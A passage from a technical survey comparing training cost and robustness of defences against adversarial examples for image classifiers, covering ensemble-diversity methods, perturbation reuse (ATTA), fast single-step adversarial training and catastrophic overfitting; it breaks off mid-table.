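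An attack that needs fewer passes would speed up training less in a larger ensemble, because each distilled image serves $N-1$ sub-models and updates therefore take up a growing share of the computation. With three sub-models, distillation accounts for up to 30 of 36 passes, and halving it would make training about 1.7 times faster. With eight, it accounts for up to 80 of 136, and halving it would make training only about 1.4 times faster.

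A developer could also save passes by distilling only from early layers. Yang and colleagues compared ensembles trained with a fixed layer to ensembles trained with the usual random choice of layer. Distilling from the seventh of 20 layers, at the end of the first group, gave 50.7% accuracy under transferred attacks, compared with 51.0% for random layers and only 37.3% for the last layer. With three sub-models, always using the seventh layer would cut the expected number of passes by about a quarter. They also found that transfer between sub-models falls early in training and suggested replacing the later epochs with a shorter fine-tuning stage, though they did not test this.

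### What the extra hours buy

For the transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues used ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks as sources. They attacked each of 1,000 test images in 30 ways and counted an image as correct only if the defended ensemble classified all 30 versions correctly. For white-box attacks, they ran 50 steps of PGD on the defended ensemble from five random starting points. The table gives the results for three sub-models.

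| Training method | Hours | Clean accuracy | Transferred, budget 0.01 | Transferred, budget 0.03 | White-box, budget 0.01 | White-box, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 2.0 | 92.8% | 20.9% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | 7.5 | 88.3% | 76.6% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 10.5 | 91.3% | 83.2% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 11.5 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
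| DVERGE with adversarial training | – | 81.4% | 79.7% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |

ADP and GAL are earlier ensemble methods that use penalties instead of attacks. Only 3% to 6% of successful attacks transferred between the sub-models of a DVERGE ensemble, compared with 60% to 70% under ADP. Under GAL, more than 80% still transferred between two of the three sub-models.

DVERGE has a clear advantage over adversarial training only for small perturbations. Under transferred attacks, it was seven points more accurate at a budget of 0.01, but five points less accurate at 0.02 (69.7% against 74.8%) and 22 points less accurate at 0.03. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. DVERGE's 14-point lead in clean accuracy may also be smaller with larger networks. ResNet-20 is small, and Mądry and colleagues' wide network kept 87.3% clean accuracy after adversarial training.

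PubDef seems to protect better against transferred attacks. It kept 88.6% accuracy against them at the usual budget and reached 96.1% on clean images, but it used a much larger network and was tested on a different set of attacks.

The white-box results expose a weakness in the basic idea. An attacker who knows all three sub-models can compute gradients through their average and search for one perturbation that works on several at once. Such a perturbation may exist even if an attack made on one sub-model almost never fools another. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that takes this into account. For a pool of $M$ models it is the smallest number of perturbations of an image that together fool a chosen share $1-\delta$ of the pool, divided by $M$:

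$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac1M\min_{V}\Big\{|V| : \text{the perturbations in } V \text{ together fool at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\Big\}$$

An attacker who can submit only one image at a time will usually fail against a three-member ensemble if fooling two of its sub-models takes two separate perturbations. Finding the exact minimum number of perturbations needed to fool a large pool of models is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a perturbation that fools many models, remove those models from the pool and repeat.

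Their experiments on MNIST show why the number of distinct attacks is worth measuring separately from the success rate. After they trained 20 varied classifiers further on labels from one shared teacher network, attackers needed noticeably fewer distinct perturbations to fool 85% of the pool, but the success rate of attacks on individual classifiers hardly changed. Pools of mixed architectures also required more distinct perturbations than pools whose members differed only in starting weights, which suggests that varying the architecture could help an ensemble too.

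### Attackers who know the training method

An attacker who knows that a company uses DVERGE could train another DVERGE ensemble as the source of the attacks. Yang and colleagues tested this with a budget of 0.03. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 23.8% with three sub-models and from 65.0% to 32.0% with eight. Separate training runs evidently produce ensembles with similar weaknesses. GAL's accuracy with three sub-models fell by a similar amount, from 39.8% to 13.8%. DVERGE therefore works best against the attacker PubDef assumes, who downloads models but can't train one.

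Adding adversarial training gives more protection. Each sub-model then trains on the others' distilled images and on PGD attacks against itself. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination with three sub-models raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4% and accuracy under transferred attacks by two points at a budget of 0.03, but lowered white-box accuracy at the same budget from 48.2% to 44.1%. The trade-off was larger with eight sub-models, where clean accuracy rose from 79.4% to 85.0% and white-box accuracy fell from 48.9% to 40.8%. Measured by the number of passes, the combination needs up to twice the computation of adversarial training for three sub-models and two and a half times for eight.

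### Larger ensembles

DVERGE's accuracy under transferred attacks at a budget of 0.03 rose from 51.0% with three sub-models to 55.0% with five and 65.0% with eight. GAL's accuracy fell from 39.8% to 21.7% over the same range. Accuracy with adversarial training barely changed, going from 73.2% to 74.9%, so DVERGE with eight sub-models was still ten points behind. DVERGE's 14-point gain took 3.7 times the training time in the runs by Cai and colleagues. An eight-member ensemble also needs eight forward passes to classify each image.

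Raising the distillation budget $\epsilon$ is another way to increase diversity, and it takes no extra passes. A larger $\epsilon$ lets the search match the ship's features more closely, so the distilled image exposes more of the sub-model's weaknesses. Each cell of this table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under transferred attacks with a test budget of 0.03.

| Sub-models | Distillation budget 0.03 | Distillation budget 0.05 | Distillation budget 0.07 |
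|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.9% / 4.2% | 92.7% / 26.6% | 91.4% / 53.2% |
| 5 | 92.3% / 30.5% | 91.5% / 57.2% | 90.2% / 66.5% |
| 8 | 91.3% / 42.8% | 91.1% / 63.6% | 89.2% / 71.3% |

With three sub-models, training with the largest budget raised robust accuracy by 49 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Training with the budget the attacker will use, as is normal in adversarial training, would have given almost no protection.

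But some pairs of sub-models in larger ensembles remained vulnerable to each other's attacks. In a five-member ensemble with a distillation budget of 0.07, 79% of attacks on the second sub-model also fooled the fourth, and 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues could not explain this. For their main results with five and eight sub-models, they chose a budget of 0.05, which gave less transfer overall, even though 0.07 gave better accuracy under transferred attacks. A developer should therefore check every pair as well as the average, because the average can be low even when a few pairs are vulnerable.

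### Penalties on outputs and gradients

Generating attacks takes most of DVERGE's computation in small ensembles. A penalty that makes sub-models differ without attacking them could reduce transfer with much less computation, if the property it penalises causes attacks to transfer.

ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) compares the scores that sub-models give to the wrong classes and rewards them for disagreeing. Ordinary training already produces those scores, so ADP doesn't need to generate attacks, but it still took twice as long as ordinary training. It gave almost no protection at a budget of 0.02 or above. With eight sub-models and a budget of 0.02, its accuracy was 4.9% under white-box attacks and 0.4% under transferred ones. White-box attacks should be stronger than transferred ones, so the lower accuracy under transferred attacks is a sign of gradient masking.

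GAL (gradient alignment loss) penalises sub-models whose losses rise in the same direction. For each pair it uses the cosine similarity of their input gradients:

$$\cos(g_i,g_j)=\frac{g_i^{\top}g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|},\qquad g_i=\nabla_x L(f_i(x),y)$$

The penalty depends on a gradient, so each weight update has to differentiate through a gradient computation. This helps explain why GAL took 7.5 hours even though it generates no attacks. GAL performed much better than ADP under transferred attacks, but it measures the gradients only at the original image. A multi-step attack moves away from that image, and the gradients may point the same way at the next step.

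*TRS* (2021) addresses this by also penalising gradients that change quickly around the image. If gradients differ at one point and change slowly, they should still differ nearby. The training loss averages the sub-models' ordinary losses and adds the average penalty over all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i}L(f_i(x),y)+\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}L_{\text{TRS}}(f_i,f_j,x,\delta)$$

Two adjustable weights inside $L_{\text{TRS}}$ balance the similarity and smoothness penalties. The method was slower than generating attacks. In *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured 350 seconds per epoch for TRS with three ResNet-20 sub-models, compared with 134 for DVERGE, 70 for GAL and 30 for ADP. Over 200 epochs, that is about 19 hours for TRS and 7.5 for DVERGE.

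The evidence that TRS is worth this time is mixed. The TRS paper reported 50.5% accuracy under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.01, while Zhang and colleagues measured 40.6% for DVERGE. In another comparison on CIFAR-10, described below, three TRS-trained ResNet-18 networks did little better than an ordinary ensemble under transferred attacks (30.8% against 30.3%).

### LOTOS: a penalty on the weights

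Penalties can also apply directly to the layers of the sub-models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, started from a known way of making a single network more robust, which they call clipping. Clipping limits how much each layer can stretch its input, so a small perturbation produces only a small change in the output. They found that it made each sub-model more robust but also made attacks transfer more often between sub-models.

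A simple bound suggests why. Suppose the losses of two models $F$ and $G$ can change by at most $L_{\max}$ times the size of a perturbation. If $R_F$ and $R_G$ are their average losses and $x_F$ is an attack of size at most $\epsilon$ made on $F$, then

$$|R_F(x_F)-R_G(x_F)|\le 2L_{\max}\epsilon+|R_F(x)-R_G(x)|$$

Clipping reduces $L_{\max}$ and so limits how differently the two models can respond to the same attack. The bound doesn't prove that transfer will increase, since both losses might stay low, but it is consistent with the measured rise.

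LOTOS keeps the clipping and adds a penalty to make corresponding layers of different sub-models sensitive to different directions. Let the matrices $A$ and $B$ represent the same layer in two sub-models, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the input directions that each stretches most. In the version used for most of the experiments, the penalty for this pair is proportional to

$$\max(0,\|Av_B\|-c)+\max(0,\|Bv_A\|-c)$$

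where $c$ is a permitted amount of stretching. The penalty disappears when neither layer responds much to the other's most sensitive direction. Considering only the top direction seems crude, because a layer has many others. But in a convolutional layer neighbouring directions have similar strengths, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove for a simplified case that suppressing the top one limits the response to the next ones too. Using 15 directions reduced transfer by less than a percentage point.

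The penalty adds little computation because it involves no attack. For each layer in the penalty, a sub-model processes only $N-1$ extra inputs per batch. With three sub-models and a batch of 128 images, this adds less than 2% to the layer's computation. Clipping adds further computation because the method must estimate the most sensitive directions. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone reduced transfer about as well as applying it to all the convolutional layers, and it allowed the ensemble to mix architectures.

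Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attacked ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 50-step PGD, generating the attacks on separately trained networks of the same type. They measured robust accuracy only on images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with clipping | Robust accuracy with LOTOS |
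|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 36.3% |
| TRS | 94.4% | 30.8% | 35.9% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial training | 93.1% | 60.1% | 60.9% | 61.7% |

The clean accuracies in the table are for training without clipping or LOTOS. Adding LOTOS lowered them by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

Most of the paper's headline gain of six points over ordinary training comes from clipping, and the new penalty contributes only 1.1 points. The penalty's gain of 5.6 points when added to TRS is more convincing. After adversarial training, the penalty's gain of 0.8 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Adversarial training by itself far outperforms every method in the table that takes less compute, but it lowers clean accuracy by about two points.

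LOTOS seems better suited to large ensembles. In a separate experiment, going from three to nine sub-models raised robust accuracy from 32.2% to 45.1% with LOTOS, but only from 26.4% to 27.5% with clipping alone and from 16.4% to 17.0% with ordinary training. The number of pairs grows quadratically, as it does for DVERGE, but each pair needs so little computation that training nine sub-models should still be practical. Batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales a layer's outputs, makes LOTOS less effective because it makes clipping less accurate.

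### Half a million sub-models in one network

Cai and colleagues avoid the growth in computation by letting sub-models share weights. Their network has two copies of each convolutional layer and uses one of the two in each forward pass. Choosing a copy at each of ResNet-20's 19 layers gives $2^{19}=524{,}288$ paths, each a complete sub-model.

For each batch, they choose three paths at random, compute distilled images on each as in DVERGE, and train each path on the images from the other two. The amount of computation per batch depends on the number of paths chosen, not on the number in the network. Training took 10.9 hours, against 13.5 for a three-member DVERGE ensemble and 49.3 for an eight-member one. After training, the developer extracts a single path and deploys it, optionally after a few epochs of fine-tuning on clean images. The deployed path takes as much computation to classify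 an image as one ordinary ResNet-20. The choice of path matters little, since robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.46 points across eight random paths.

The table shows accuracy under transferred attacks with a budget of 8/255. Cai and colleagues trained the adversarial baselines with smaller budgets as well, and the table includes the baselines trained with a budget of 0.01, which had the best clean accuracy.

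| Training method | Networks used per image | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 61.6% | 49.7% | 39.5% | 31.4% |
| Ensemble-in-One | 1 | 65.5% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 33.7% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 70.4% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 13.1% |
| Ensemble-in-One, three separate runs | 3 | 69.4% | 54.3% | 50.5% | 35.9% |

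A single path was more robust than the whole DVERGE ensemble on both datasets, though less accurate on clean images. A single path has no other sub-models to combine with, so its robustness is hard to attribute to combining sub-models with different weaknesses. When parts of the method were removed, training a network only on distilled images made from itself still gave 69.8% accuracy under transferred attacks on CIFAR-10. Adding the random paths raised this to 70.3%, and training each path on the others' images raised it to 75.4%. Most of the robustness therefore came from something close to adversarial training. Two random paths also share about half their layers, so even an attack on another path is partly an attack on the path in training.

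Using more paths per batch makes training computationally heavy again. Five and eight paths improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy, and the computation grew roughly with the square of the number of paths. Cai and colleagues recommend using three.

### Changing the training data instead

All the methods so far train the sub-models together, so the sub-models need accelerator memory at the same time. Zhang and colleagues give each sub-model a differently altered copy of the training set, so the developer can train the sub-models one at a time or on separate machines.

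The method uses a Fourier transform to represent an image as a sum of wave patterns. The strongest patterns usually determine what a person sees, so the method alters only the weak ones. The version that needs the least computation replaces the weak patterns with random noise. A stronger version replaces them with patterns from an attack that moves the image toward a particular wrong class, but keeps the correct label for training. Training on a cat image altered toward "dog" should make it harder for attacks to get other cats classified as dogs.

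If every sub-model trained against every such change, they would all resemble adversarially trained models and probably lose clean accuracy. The method therefore leaves each sub-model vulnerable to some changes but ensures that a majority is protected against each one. Ten classes give $10\times 9=90$ possible changes from one class to another. With three sub-models, each omits a different 30 changes from its training data, so two of the three have trained against any given change. For $M$ sub-models, each change may be missing from the training data of at most $\lceil M/2\rceil-1$ of them.

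The table gives the results for three ResNet-20 sub-models on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks. The hybrid version uses noise for the weakest patterns and attacks for somewhat stronger ones.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.02 | AutoAttack, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 30 | 91.8% | 14.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GAL | 70 | 91.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
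| DVERGE | 134 | 91.4% | 40.6% | 11.5% | 43.3% |
| Altered data, noise | 37 | 89.9% | 45.4% | 12.2% | 46.1% |
| Altered data, hybrid | 114 | 90.2% | 48.5% | 20.0% | 51.6% |

The noise version matched or slightly exceeded DVERGE's robustness in little more than a quarter of the training time, but lost 1.5 points of accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD, so accuracies should be lower under AutoAttack, but they are higher for DVERGE and both new methods. Zhang and colleagues also define the ensemble's output as a vote among the sub-models. A vote has no useful gradient, so the strength of a white-box attack depends on how it replaces the votes with smooth scores. These results are therefore better evidence of the relative training times than of white-box robustness.

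The hybrid version might be faster than the table suggests. It attacks each image toward only one class, and its attacks do not depend on the other sub-models, so the developer could compute them once before training. That should take far less than the roughly four hours that the hybrid version adds over 200 epochs, so the implementation probably repeats some of this work. Removing the repetition could bring its training time close to that of the noise version, although this would need testing.

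Increasing the number of sub-models from three to eight raised accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.02 from 19.4% to 27.3%, but 20 sub-models reached only 28.9%. Since the sub-models train independently, the computation grows only in proportion to their number.

### Attacking the ensemble as a whole

DVERGE computes each attack on a single sub-model, but a white-box attacker will target the average of all the sub-models. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) computes the training attacks on that average. Every sub-model then trains on the same attacked images but with its own optimiser.

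Their method also puts more weight on images that divide the other sub-models. If sub-models $b$ and $c$ disagree about an attacked image, sub-model $a$ can decide the ensemble's answer. If $b$ and $c$ are both confidently right or wrong, changing $a$ makes little difference. For an original image $x$ and its attacked version $\tilde x$, sub-model $a$ therefore gets the additional loss

$$e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\;\big\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\big\|^2$$

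where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities that the other two assign to the correct class. The squared term penalises any change in $a$'s output caused by the attack. With $\mu=5$, an image to which $b$ and $c$ assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a weight of $e^4$, about 55 times that of an image on which they agree. A similar term for clean images helps to preserve clean accuracy.

The disagreement weights take almost no computation, because every sub-model has to process the attacked images anyway. With $N$ sub-models and a $k$-step attack, each image needs about $N(k+2)$ passes, including one per sub-model for the clean image. For a ten-step attack, this is 36 passes with three sub-models and 96 with eight. DVERGE also needs 36 with three, but up to 136 with eight.

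Li and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using three ResNet-20 networks and white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031. The earlier methods seem to have been combined with adversarial training, since DVERGE without it kept only 2.2% accuracy at nearly the same budget. FASTEN, a 2023 method, saves time by using faster, weaker attacks in training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
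|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| FASTEN | 81.2% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Attacks on the whole ensemble, no extra losses | 85.5% | 56.4% | – |
| The full method | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

The full method trained slightly more slowly than FASTEN and faster than the others. Most of its lead under PGD-20 came from attacking the average and giving each sub-model its own optimiser, which beat FASTEN by five points without the new losses. Those losses added another 2.9 points, of which the disagreement weights contributed only 0.8. A developer who needs white-box protection could therefore start with this plain form of adversarial training, which takes $N(k+1)$ passes per image, and add a diversity method only if it clearly improves results on the same network.

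## Reusing old perturbations and taking fewer attack steps

PGD training discards each perturbation after a single weight update. ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples) keeps it for the next epoch, so the previous epoch's model acts as the source model and each new attack needs only a little refinement. Other fast methods start each perturbation from scratch but take only one attack step. They save about as much computation, but some can lose almost all their robustness partway through training.

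### The previous epoch as a source model

Zheng and colleagues first checked how well attacks transfer between epochs. They adversarially trained a target model, computed attacks on its checkpoints from the three preceding epochs, and compared the errors and loss that these attacks caused on each checkpoint and on the target. The ratios were above 0.93 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, higher than for three models trained in the same way from different random seeds. This is probably because the weights change little between neighbouring epochs, so the decision boundaries barely move.

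Attack strength also builds up across epochs. Zheng and colleagues took one gradient step on each of several successive checkpoints, starting each step from the previous perturbation, and measured the loss on the last checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, ten single steps over ten epochs caused as much loss as PGD-12 on the last model alone. On MNIST, 40 single steps matched PGD-35. A step on an old checkpoint therefore strengthens the attack about as much as a step on the current one. Accumulating steps saves computation because the model trains on the perturbation after every step, so ten steps produce ten training examples instead of the one produced by ten fresh PGD steps.

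### How ATTA carries a perturbation forward

ATTA stores a perturbed copy of every training image. In each epoch, it processes each image in four steps:

1. Crop and flip the original image and its perturbed copy in the same way, and record the transformation.
2. Starting from the perturbed copy, take $k$ attack steps on the current model, keeping the result within the budget around the original image.
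3. Update the weights on the attacked image, with its correct label.
4. Reverse the crop and flip, and store the new perturbation for the next epoch.

The fourth step is called inverse data augmentation. Cropping on CIFAR-10 usually starts by adding a four-pixel border, so ATTA stores a perturbation for the whole padded image. Any part that falls outside one crop is still available for the next. The perturbations for the whole training set contain 240 million values and take up about 1 GB at full precision.

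This realignment raised ATTA's robust accuracy by more than eight points but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.65% to 85.71%. Training on weak attacks typically produces high clean accuracy and low robustness, which suggests that the misaligned perturbations had lost much of their strength.

The weights change quickly early in training, so perturbations from those epochs soon become useless. ATTA therefore replaces the stored perturbations with small random ones every ten epochs on CIFAR-10. One step moves a pixel by 0.015 and the budget is 0.031, so in the first epoch after a reset the model trains on attacks that reach only about half the budget. On MNIST, with steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, a perturbation needs about 30 epochs to reach the full budget, and Zheng and colleagues never reset it during the 60 epochs of training.

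The attack also needs a stable objective. ATTA can be combined with TRADES, a loss that compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Computing the attacks against the correct label, instead of the model's own changing output, raised this combination's robust accuracy from 52.08% to 54.50%.

### Where the fifteenfold speed-up comes from

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using a wide network and the same type of GPU. They measured robust accuracy against PGD-20. The table also includes free adversarial training, discussed below.

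| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.18% | 22.3% | 435 min |
| PGD-10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 min |
| Free adversarial training | 85.54% | 47.68% | 640 min |
| ATTA, one step | 85.71% | 50.96% | 134 min |
| ATTA, three steps | 85.44% | 52.56% | 267 min |
| ATTA, ten steps | 83.80% | 54.33% | 690 min |

One-step ATTA trained in 134 minutes, 15 times faster than PGD-10, and was almost four points more robust. The PGD-10 run spent 214 minutes on weight updates alone, so generating attacks faster can't explain the whole difference in training time.

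The ten-step version of ATTA helps to separate the causes. It takes eleven passes per example in each epoch, exactly as PGD-10 does, yet it finished 2.9 times faster. This part of the speed-up has nothing to do with the number of attack steps. Going from ten steps to one then made ATTA another 5.1 times faster, close to the factor of 5.5 that the pass count predicts:

$$\frac{2027}{134}\approx\frac{2027}{690}\times\frac{690}{134}\approx 2.9\times 5.1\approx 15$$

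The first factor most likely comes from the training schedule. ATTA ran for 40 epochs. For the baseline, Zheng and colleagues used the original PGD code with its recommended settings, and its running time corresponds to nearly 120 epochs at ATTA's speed. Slower code may account for some of the difference. A developer who already uses a short schedule should expect one-step ATTA to be about five times faster than PGD-10, not fifteen.

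The gain in robustness is also uncertain without a PGD-10 run on the 40-epoch schedule. With TRADES, ten-step ATTA reached 57.34% and PGD-10 reached 56.6%, so most of the advantage disappeared. One-step ATTA with TRADES reached 54.50%, about two points below PGD-10, but took 199 minutes instead of 2,028. It is safest to conclude that reusing perturbations preserves most of PGD-10's robustness with far less computation.

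The MNIST results show the effect of reuse more clearly. A model trained with PGD-1 had 15.82% accuracy under PGD-40, while one trained with one-step ATTA had 96.31%, about the same as with PGD-40 training (96.21%). Training took 297 seconds with one-step ATTA and 3,933 seconds with PGD-40.

On ImageNet, with a small perturbation budget of 2/255, two-step ATTA trained in 97 hours on one consumer GPU and reached 60.70% accuracy on clean images and 43.51% under PGD-100. Free adversarial training had reached similar accuracy under PGD-100 (43.40%) and higher accuracy on clean images (64.44%), in about 50 hours on four older data-centre GPUs.

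### Free adversarial training and single-step training

Free adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets two uses from one gradient computation. Backpropagation already passes through every layer to compute the gradient for the weights. Continuing it to the input also gives the gradient for the image. The method repeats each batch $m$ times, and each repetition updates both:

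$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and both gradients come from the same pass at the old weights. After $m$ repetitions, the image has had $m$ attack steps and the model $m$ weight updates. If the developer also divides the number of epochs by $m$, the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training. However, each attack step is one weight update out of date. ATTA has a similar drawback on a longer timescale, since it reuses each perturbation a whole epoch later.

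In Zheng and colleagues' test, the method with eight repetitions matched PGD-10's robustness in less than a third of the time, but it took nearly five times as long as one-step ATTA.

In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter returned to single-step training and added a random start. The attack first adds noise $u$, drawn separately for each pixel value from the range $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and then takes one gradient step:

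$$x_{\text{adv}}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x+u+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x+u,y)\big)$$

Adding noise takes no extra pass, so training takes two passes per example in each epoch. Training on a similar attack, which Tramèr and colleagues tried in 2017, gave an MNIST network little protection against PGD. The 2020 version works much better on CIFAR-10, but not in every run.

### Catastrophic overfitting

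Wong and colleagues also identified the reason for the bad runs, a failure now known as catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD falls towards zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed clean accuracy. The model has become robust to little besides the exact attack used in training. Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden form of the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017.

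In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, for example, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random starts and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. The collapse happened in the 13th epoch. The table compares the checkpoint that did best under PGD-10 with the final model.

| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-10 |
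|---|---|---|---|
| Best under PGD-10 | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% |
| Final | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |

A developer who watched only the first two columns would think that training was going extremely well.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined the loss surface of a collapsed model trained with a budget of 8/255 and attacked the model with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but much lower for one of 2/255, although both steps go in the same direction. The model classifies the image correctly near the point where the training attack lands but misclassifies it at some points between there and the original image. PGD finds these errors because it takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern epsilon overfitting and attribute it to using a fixed step size in training.

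Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model learns to read the label from the perturbation. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the perturbation can contain a faint pattern typical of the image's class. A model that uses this pattern will classify attacked images better than clean ones. This resembles a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small trigger in the training data and the model learns to react to it.

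To test the idea, they added a term to the training loss that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. With this term, the random-start run no longer collapsed and ended with 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10. This supports the explanation, though other changes to the attack also prevent the collapse. They also found that fine-tuning a collapsed model on clean images restored its robustness for a while, but the model then collapsed again.

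The two explanations are compatible, since a model that recognises a pattern only at full strength would also have an oddly shaped loss surface. Neither explanation lets researchers predict before training whether a run will collapse.

### How to notice the collapse

The simplest check is to attack a held-out validation set with PGD-10 after every epoch. On 1,000 images this takes about 10,000 passes, roughly a tenth as many as a single-step epoch on CIFAR-10. The check also lets the developer keep the best earlier checkpoint if the run fails.

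The attack used for validation has to be strong enough to detect catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 through the collapse. Accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% while the model was failing against PGD-10. A developer who validated with PGD-3 to save compute would have missed the failure.

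Checking once per epoch also catches the drop late, because in Pan's run it took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. The only early sign was a fall in the cosine similarity between the single-step attack and a PGD attack on the same images, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop. Measuring this requires running PGD during training, which is impractical at every batch.

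Teymourian and colleagues propose a measure that needs no extra passes, called PertAlign. It is the cosine similarity between two gradients that single-step training computes anyway:

$$\text{PertAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x'+\delta,y)\big)$$

The first gradient comes from the attack, at the randomly perturbed image $x'$. The second comes from the weight update, at the attacked image $x'+\delta$, once backpropagation continues to the input. If the loss surface is nearly flat or evenly sloped, the two gradients point the same way and the value is close to 1. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$, they show that

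$$1-\text{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left\|\Big(\frac{Hv}{\|g\|}\Big)_{\perp g}\right\|^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The symbol $\perp g$ means that only the part perpendicular to the gradient counts. PertAlign therefore falls when the surface curves in a way that turns the gradient, which is what makes a single step unreliable.

During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. That fifty-batch warning is long enough for an automatic response but too short for a person to step in. Teymourian and colleagues report that a drop in PertAlign accompanied every collapse they observed. They don't give a threshold for raising an alarm, and normal values range from near 1 for vision transformers to as low as 0.7 for some ResNets.

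### Remedies and what they add to the cost

Adding more noise is the remedy that needs the least computation, since training still takes two passes. N-FGSM draws the random start from a range wider than the perturbation budget and does not clip the result back to that budget. The extra variety makes it harder for the model to adapt to one exact perturbation.

GradAlign attacks the problem more directly. It adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a nearby point disagree:

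$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+u,y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The formula looks much like PertAlign, but training has to reduce this quantity as well as measure it. Each weight update must therefore differentiate through a gradient, as in the ensemble method GAL. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, this made training on CIFAR-10 almost three times as long as with random starts. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD training at 28,573. A remedy that takes more time than the method it is meant to replace has little use.

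A third group of methods revives ATTA's idea by starting each single-step attack from earlier perturbations. These are already harmful, so the finished attack is stronger than one that starts from noise. FGSM-PGI does this and also penalises changes in the model's output between the starting point and the finished attack. It took about 40% longer than random starts on CIFAR-10, and on larger images the stored information fills much of the accelerator's memory.

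Reusing perturbations does not guarantee stability. Zhao and colleagues trained FGSM-MEP, which starts from a running average of the perturbations from earlier epochs, with the budget of 16/255. It collapsed in the 12th epoch, one epoch before the random-start run, and its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.08%. These tests don't show whether ATTA would collapse in the same way. Its published results use the smaller budget and show no sign of collapse, but a developer who uses the one-step version should still monitor for it.

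### Fast methods under one protocol

Pan and Yao trained every method in their benchmark for 100 epochs with a small ResNet, the same augmentation and no extra data. They ran each method three times and used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. NuAT penalises differences between a batch's outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes information about the label from the training process. ATTA was not in the benchmark.

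| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1,996 s |
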